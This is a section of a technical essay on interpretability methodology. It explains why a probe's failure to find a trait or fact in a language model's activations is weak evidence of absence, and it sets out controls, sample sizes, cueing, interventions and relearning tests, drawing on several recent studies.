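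The proof has exceptions. A model can't distinguish two tokens whose input vectors are identical, and rounding can merge activations that were slightly different. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such mergers in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

If a text determines whether Mara is impulsive, the model's activations on that text must determine it too. In Shannon's sense of information, which places no limit on the reader's computing power, the activations contain as much information about her as the text does, even in an untrained model with random weights. A claim that the information is absent from the activations is therefore nearly always false in this sense, and its presence does not show whether the model has inferred what Mara is like.

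The theorem doesn't cover traits of the model itself, which need not appear in the text at all.

### Usable information

A more helpful measure takes the reader's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore defined information relative to a family of permitted readers, V:

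I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

- X is the evidence, here an activation.
- Y is what the reader has to predict, here whether the trait is present.
- V is the family of readers, such as all linear probes.
- H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average error that any reader in the family can achieve without seeing X. The error on one example is −log of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. If the trait is present in half of the examples, the best guess is 50% each time, and the error is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2).
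- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error when the reader can see X. A reader that always gave 80% to the correct answer would have an error of 0.32 bits.
- I_V(X → Y) is the reduction in error that comes from seeing X, which in this example is 0.68 bits.

The result can depend entirely on the family. In the earlier case of a trait that doesn't lie along one straight line, one number in the activation is 0 when a character is cautious and either +2 or −2, equally often, when the character is impulsive. Half of the characters are impulsive.

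| Family of readers | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Logistic probe on the number | 0 bits |
| One threshold, with any probability on each side | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic probe on the square of the number | 1 bit |

The first probe can only give probabilities that rise or fall steadily with the number. If it gives "impulsive" a higher probability at +2, it must give it a lower one at −2, so it does best by answering 50% every time. The threshold reader can isolate the +2 cases but treats −2 and 0 alike. A researcher who tried only the first probe would find nothing, even though the number contains all the information.

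A probe's failure is evidence only about what probes of the same type can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

An equation from Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes, splits a probe's average error into its sources:

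probe's error = uncertainty about the label − Shannon information in the activation + the probe's own shortcomings

Suppose the label has an uncertainty of 1 bit and the probe's error is 0.95 bits. The activation might contain only 0.05 bits of information about the label, or it might contain the full bit and the probe might fail to extract most of it. If the text determines Mara's character, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activation contains the full bit.

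Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon information. Decrypting a message adds no information to it, but makes its contents usable. Similarly, a later layer can make a trait readable by a linear probe that failed on an earlier layer. A claim that a trait is absent at layer 10 therefore doesn't carry over to layer 20.

A powerful enough reader could reconstruct the story from the activations and judge Mara for itself, so its success would be evidence about the reader and the story rather than the model. A simple reader's success is therefore strong evidence that a trait is present, but strong evidence of absence requires that powerful readers fail too. It makes sense to report results for several families of readers, from linear probes to small neural networks, and to compare them with what the model's own later layers could plausibly compute.

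### Enough examples

Even within one family, a result close to guessing may reflect a small sample. If a probe is right on a fraction p of n independent test examples, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a probe gets 52% right when half of the examples show the trait.

| Test examples | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 points | 45.1% to 58.9% |
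| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 50.6% to 53.4% |

With 200 examples, the probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from chance to nearly 59%. With 5,000, it is very likely slightly above chance and very unlikely to be as high as 55%. The larger sample therefore gives better evidence that the signal is weak, even though it also makes the result statistically significant. A researcher who wants to claim absence should decide beforehand how small a signal would be negligible, then test enough examples to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below that threshold.

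The examples also have to be independent. Five thousand sentences about twenty people contain much less evidence about character than five thousand sentences about different people, because a probe that misjudges one person will tend to misjudge them in every sentence.

A large test set can't make up for a small training set, because it measures how well one particular probe works, while the claim concerns the best probe in the family. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on how far an estimate of usable information can be from the true value. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. It is also wider for more flexible families. If accuracy is still rising when the researcher runs out of training examples, the researcher can't yet conclude that no probe in the family can read the trait.

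### An absence claim about facts

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) made a claim of this kind about factual knowledge. They compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, by restricting each weight in its main layers to one of three values. They called the result Cloe and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each.

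Cloe answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions and got 22.97% right. It might still have contained the answers but lost the ability to choose a letter, so the researchers trained a linear probe on 8,000 examples to predict the correct letter from activations in the last layer, and tested it on 14,042 questions. The probe was right 43.76% of the time for the original model but only 26.19% for Cloe. The researchers concluded that the compression had removed much of the specialist knowledge, not just hidden it.

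The original model is a good positive control because it shows that the probe can find answers of realistic strength in a network of the same design. The sample is also large enough, giving a margin of about 0.7 points on the probe's score for Cloe. That score is slightly above 25%, but the probe may have achieved this just by favouring a common letter. Cloe nearly always answered "A" and scored about 23%, so "A" must be correct less often than the other letters are on average, and at least one of the others must be correct on 25.7% of the questions or more.

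The claim has weaker support for other layers and other kinds of probe. Malik and colleagues report results for a linear probe on the last layer, so the knowledge might survive in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The probe also had to predict an answer letter, and a network might retain a fact but fail to connect it with option C.

Another of their measurements shows why the control matters. When they scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, Cloe got 27.3% and the original model got 27.0%. This test can't show that Cloe has lost the knowledge, because it doesn't detect that knowledge in the original model either. Without the original model's score, Cloe's result would have looked like further evidence of lost knowledge.

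The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that compression made the correct letters almost undetectable to a linear probe in the last layer. This small study is a useful example mainly because it includes a control that many claims of absence lack.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

Varied cues matter because a model may give a fact in one context but not in another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 13 language models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tried to separate those a model had never stored from those it had stored but couldn't recall.

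The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of models such as GPT-5, so they tested storage, which they call encoding, through the models' behaviour. They gave the model the original article up to the point where the answer appears. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question placed at the end. They ran each task eight times and counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were correct. The models had to answer without reasoning first so that they couldn't work the answer out, and the researchers chose facts that were hard to guess from the preceding text.

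The recall test did not include the article. Two of its four questions asked for the second item in the fact (where did Oasis first play?) and two asked for the first (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A fact counted as recalled only if it passed the same threshold on all four.

The frontier models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. With reasoning, the reasoning-trained models recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed when answering directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. This supports the distinction between encoded and unencoded facts, since reasoning should help more when the answer is already stored.

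Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoded, but all four questions to count as recalled. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would seem to have encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and recalled only 66% (0.9⁴). The size of the gap therefore doesn't directly measure how much harder recall is. But when an encoded fact fails the recall test, the model has still produced it in one context and missed it in another, so the missed question alone would have been poor evidence that the fact wasn't stored.

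Whether a model retrieved a fact also depended on how the question was asked. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than questions in the original direction for any of the 13 models. The models could recognize the connection in both directions but had trouble producing the name that the reverse question asked for.

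The same approach could test for traits that have an original context. A researcher could test whether a model has stored the judgement that Hamlet is indecisive by giving the model the opening of an essay that makes that judgement. No such text exists for Mara. For a trait acquired in fine-tuning, as in AuditBench's document-trained models, the best cue might be the start of a training document. Failure with the best available cue would still not prove that the trait is absent. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks may miss some encoded facts.

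### Supplying the first token

A much smaller cue can also recover an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

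As in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, the cue may only have helped with guessing. Someone asked to name an Olympic host city beginning with "P" may say Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their cues, so that a question whose answer was Paris was also given the start of "London", and vice versa. They matched the two cues for how likely the model was to produce them, and looked only at questions where the correct cue wasn't among the model's top candidates.

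If the cue worked only by narrowing the options, the models should have continued both starts with equal confidence. The four models tested this way were more confident after the correct start on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models held some information about the answers, but weak evidence about any single answer, because they were more confident after the incorrect start on at least a third of the questions. Sok and colleagues do not treat every error that the cue corrects as evidence of a stored fact.

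The guessing problem would be worse for traits, because there are fewer common trait words than names of people and places. Given "im" as the start of a one-word description, a model might write "impulsive" about anyone. The swapped design would help here too. The researcher could follow stories about both impulsive and cautious characters with the start of each word, and check whether the model assigns each word a higher probability when it fits the character.

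### A memory that the network couldn't read

In much simpler networks, researchers can inspect the memory directly. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, studied recurrent networks with about 78,000 parameters. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory forward as it reads, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier positions. Each network read pairs of arbitrary symbols scattered among noise. Each pair consisted of a key and a value, and the network then had to give the value that went with a given key.

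Seven networks that used a modified way of reading the memory never learned the task and were right about 3% of the time, no better than chance. Aquino-Michaels trained a linear decoder to read values from their memory. It recovered 52.3% of the values with the stored key, but only 4.8% with the key of a different pair from the same sequence. Thirteen failed networks of the standard design gave nearly the same results (52.3% and 5.2%), although some of them scored up to 14% on the task.

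The wrong key is an important control because it shows that the decoder found the value belonging to a particular key, not just any value in the sequence. For Mara, the equivalent would be to check that a reader finds impulsiveness when looking for her trait and not when looking for her brother's.

Aquino-Michaels also replaced the network's own request to the memory with the stored key, which might be expected to improve retrieval. In networks that had already learned the task, which served as a positive control, this reduced accuracy from 93–97% to 19–40%. Low accuracy after the same intervention in a network that had failed to learn the task would therefore not have shown that its memory was empty.

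These networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so the figures don't show how often language models have this problem. But similar cases occur in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one. Guessing would have been right about 2% of the time.

### Word length appears when the model needs it

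Conversely, a model can answer a question about a property that a probe couldn't find beforehand. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for properties of words, such as their last letter and their length, in 16 open-weight models. They put each word into a sentence that contained no question about it, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and trained linear probes on the activations at the word's own tokens. They also read the activation just before the model answered a question about the property.

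They compared each probe with a floor, the accuracy of the best simple predictor that knew only certain facts about the word. For length, the predictor knew which letters the word contained but not their order or how often each occurred. The results are in percentage points above the floor:

| Property | At the word, no question | At the answer, after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +31.4 | not compared here |
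| Word length | +0.3 | +38.3 |

The last letter was readable at the word, but length was readable above the floor only at the answer position. The two length figures come from slightly different prompts, because the second included three worked examples. When the prompt had three examples but no question, only 15% to 16% of the signal at the answer position remained, so most of that signal depended on the question.

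A word with seven different letters has at least seven letters in total, so the letter set already predicts length to some extent. A gain of 0.3 points therefore means that a linear probe found almost nothing about length beyond what the letter set would give, not that the activations contained no information about it. A non-linear probe might have found more, as the researchers acknowledge, and the tokens determine the length in any case.

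Acharya and colleagues describe length as "assembled" at the answer position. They leave open whether the model calculates length there, combines information from several tokens, or converts information it already has into a form that a linear probe can read. Any of these would increase usable information without adding anything to the text.

If a model judges a story character's impulsiveness only when asked about it, a probe at the story's tokens might not detect the trait, even though the model would answer correctly. A researcher could then say that the trait wasn't linearly decodable before the question, but not that the model lacked the information needed to infer it.

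### Erasing and relearning

All the readers so far examine activations without changing them. An intervention changes them and can detect information that no available reader can decode. For example, a researcher can write a second story in which Mara is cautious, record the activations at her name and copy them into the model while it processes the original story. If the model's answer changes to say that she plans ahead, the copied activations must have carried information relevant to the answer. If nothing changes, the researcher has to copy the activations at other positions too before claiming that the information isn't there.

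In amnesic probing, a form of ablation, the researcher removes the information that a probe uses and measures the effect on behaviour. If the behaviour does not change, the model may still be using a second copy of the information or a non-linear version that the erasure missed. Training a new probe after the erasure helps check for this. If the new probe succeeds, the erasure was incomplete, and the unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

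Neither method shows what the weights hold. A model may stop displaying a trait because training has either removed the trait's representation or suppressed its expression. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that suppression can come long before removal.

Researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. In the main experiment, they then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The share of excluded forms in the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. But when the models read an excluded form, they still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and used it to predict what came next. Their activations for excluded forms and their permitted equivalents remained almost the same. The models' ability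 to interpret excluded forms began to decline only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

The researchers traced the two changes to different causes. The difference between the old and new training text caused suppression, and the time this took was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The later loss came from random drift in the weights as small errors built up, and the time it took was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the rate would therefore double the time to suppression but quadruple the time to loss. A transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation between suppression and loss.

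If personality traits follow the same pattern, a model trained to stop giving impulsive advice may still recognize impulsiveness in others and use it to predict what they will do, so the absence of such advice would be poor evidence that the trait had been removed. But the slow drift shows that removal is possible, so a suppressed trait may no longer be stored.

A relearning test can help to distinguish a trait that is not stored from one that is stored but does not appear in the model's output. The researcher briefly trains the model to show the trait again and compares its progress with that of a similar model that never had it. If the first model needs 50 examples and the second needs 1,000, the first model's weights probably retained something useful. The limited training that Kane and colleagues used to find hidden tendencies relies on the same idea.

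Without the comparison model, fast learning proves little. For example, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Malik and colleagues' compressed model on a sentiment task from 61.9% to 89.8%. This shows the model could still learn, but not whether it had retained any particular fact. The retraining examples also must not teach the model what the test measures. If a model has supposedly forgotten ten facts, retraining it on five and testing it on the other five is much more informative than testing it on the five it has just seen.

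Fast relearning is evidence that something relevant survived, though it could be a related skill rather than the trait itself. Slow relearning is evidence that the trait is absent, but only if the same test detects the trait in a model where developers have suppressed it without removing it.

### Tendencies without a representation

A model might show no representation of impulsiveness on any of these tests and still behave impulsively. As with Dennett's chess program, the tendency may come from how the parts work together. Suppose a program considers options in order and takes the first it rates at 5 or more. If the options are rated 6, 9 and 7, it takes the first even though the second is rated highest. An observer could reasonably call the program impulsive, but it contains only ratings, an order and a minimum score.

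Raising the minimum to 8 makes the program choose the option rated 9. Changing this one number makes the program more patient, but the number doesn't describe its character, and the program can't use it to answer whether it is impulsive. So finding a setting that controls a trait is not enough to show that the trait has a dedicated representation. Better evidence would be a part of the network that varies with the trait in many situations and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as predicting its own choices or describing itself.

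A probe cannot show whether a model stores a trait of its own if that trait never varies. If a model is always impulsive, every activation has the same label, and the probe has nothing to distinguish. In Xu and colleagues' formula, H_V(Y|∅) is then zero, because a reader can predict the label perfectly without seeing the activations. The usable information is therefore also zero, whether or not the model stores the trait. As with self-ratings, the researcher needs models that differ in the trait, or situations in which the same model is more or less impulsive.

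A researcher can also mistake an action for a trait. Just before a model writes "book it now", its last activation must already make those words likely, so a probe at that point can predict the impulsive choice. A stricter test would train the probe on travel decisions and apply it to decisions about money or work. If the probe fails on those decisions, and interventions that change one kind of decision do not affect the others, the model may have several separate habits that people group under one word. To support that conclusion, the researcher would need to show that the same test finds a shared representation in a model that has one.

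Few studies will include every test. The table lists what a researcher can still claim about a negative result when one is missing.

| Missing test | Claim that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Positive control | This method found nothing, perhaps because it doesn't work here. |
| Other layers and positions | The method didn't find the trait at this layer and position. |
| Varied cues | These prompts rarely lead the model to name the trait. |
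| Multi-token words, when using the J-lens | No single-token name for the trait ranked highly. |
| Other families of reader | The trait isn't readable by, for example, a linear probe. |
| Enough test examples | The probe's accuracy is probably below the upper end of its interval, such as 59%. |
| Intervention on the activations | These readers can't recover the trait, but the model may still use it. |
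| Relearning | The model doesn't show the trait now, but its weights may have kept it. |
| Models that differ in the trait | Activations don't distinguish the situations tested, which leaves a constant trait of the model open. |
| Transfer between situations | The model acts this way in the cases tested, with or without a shared representation. |
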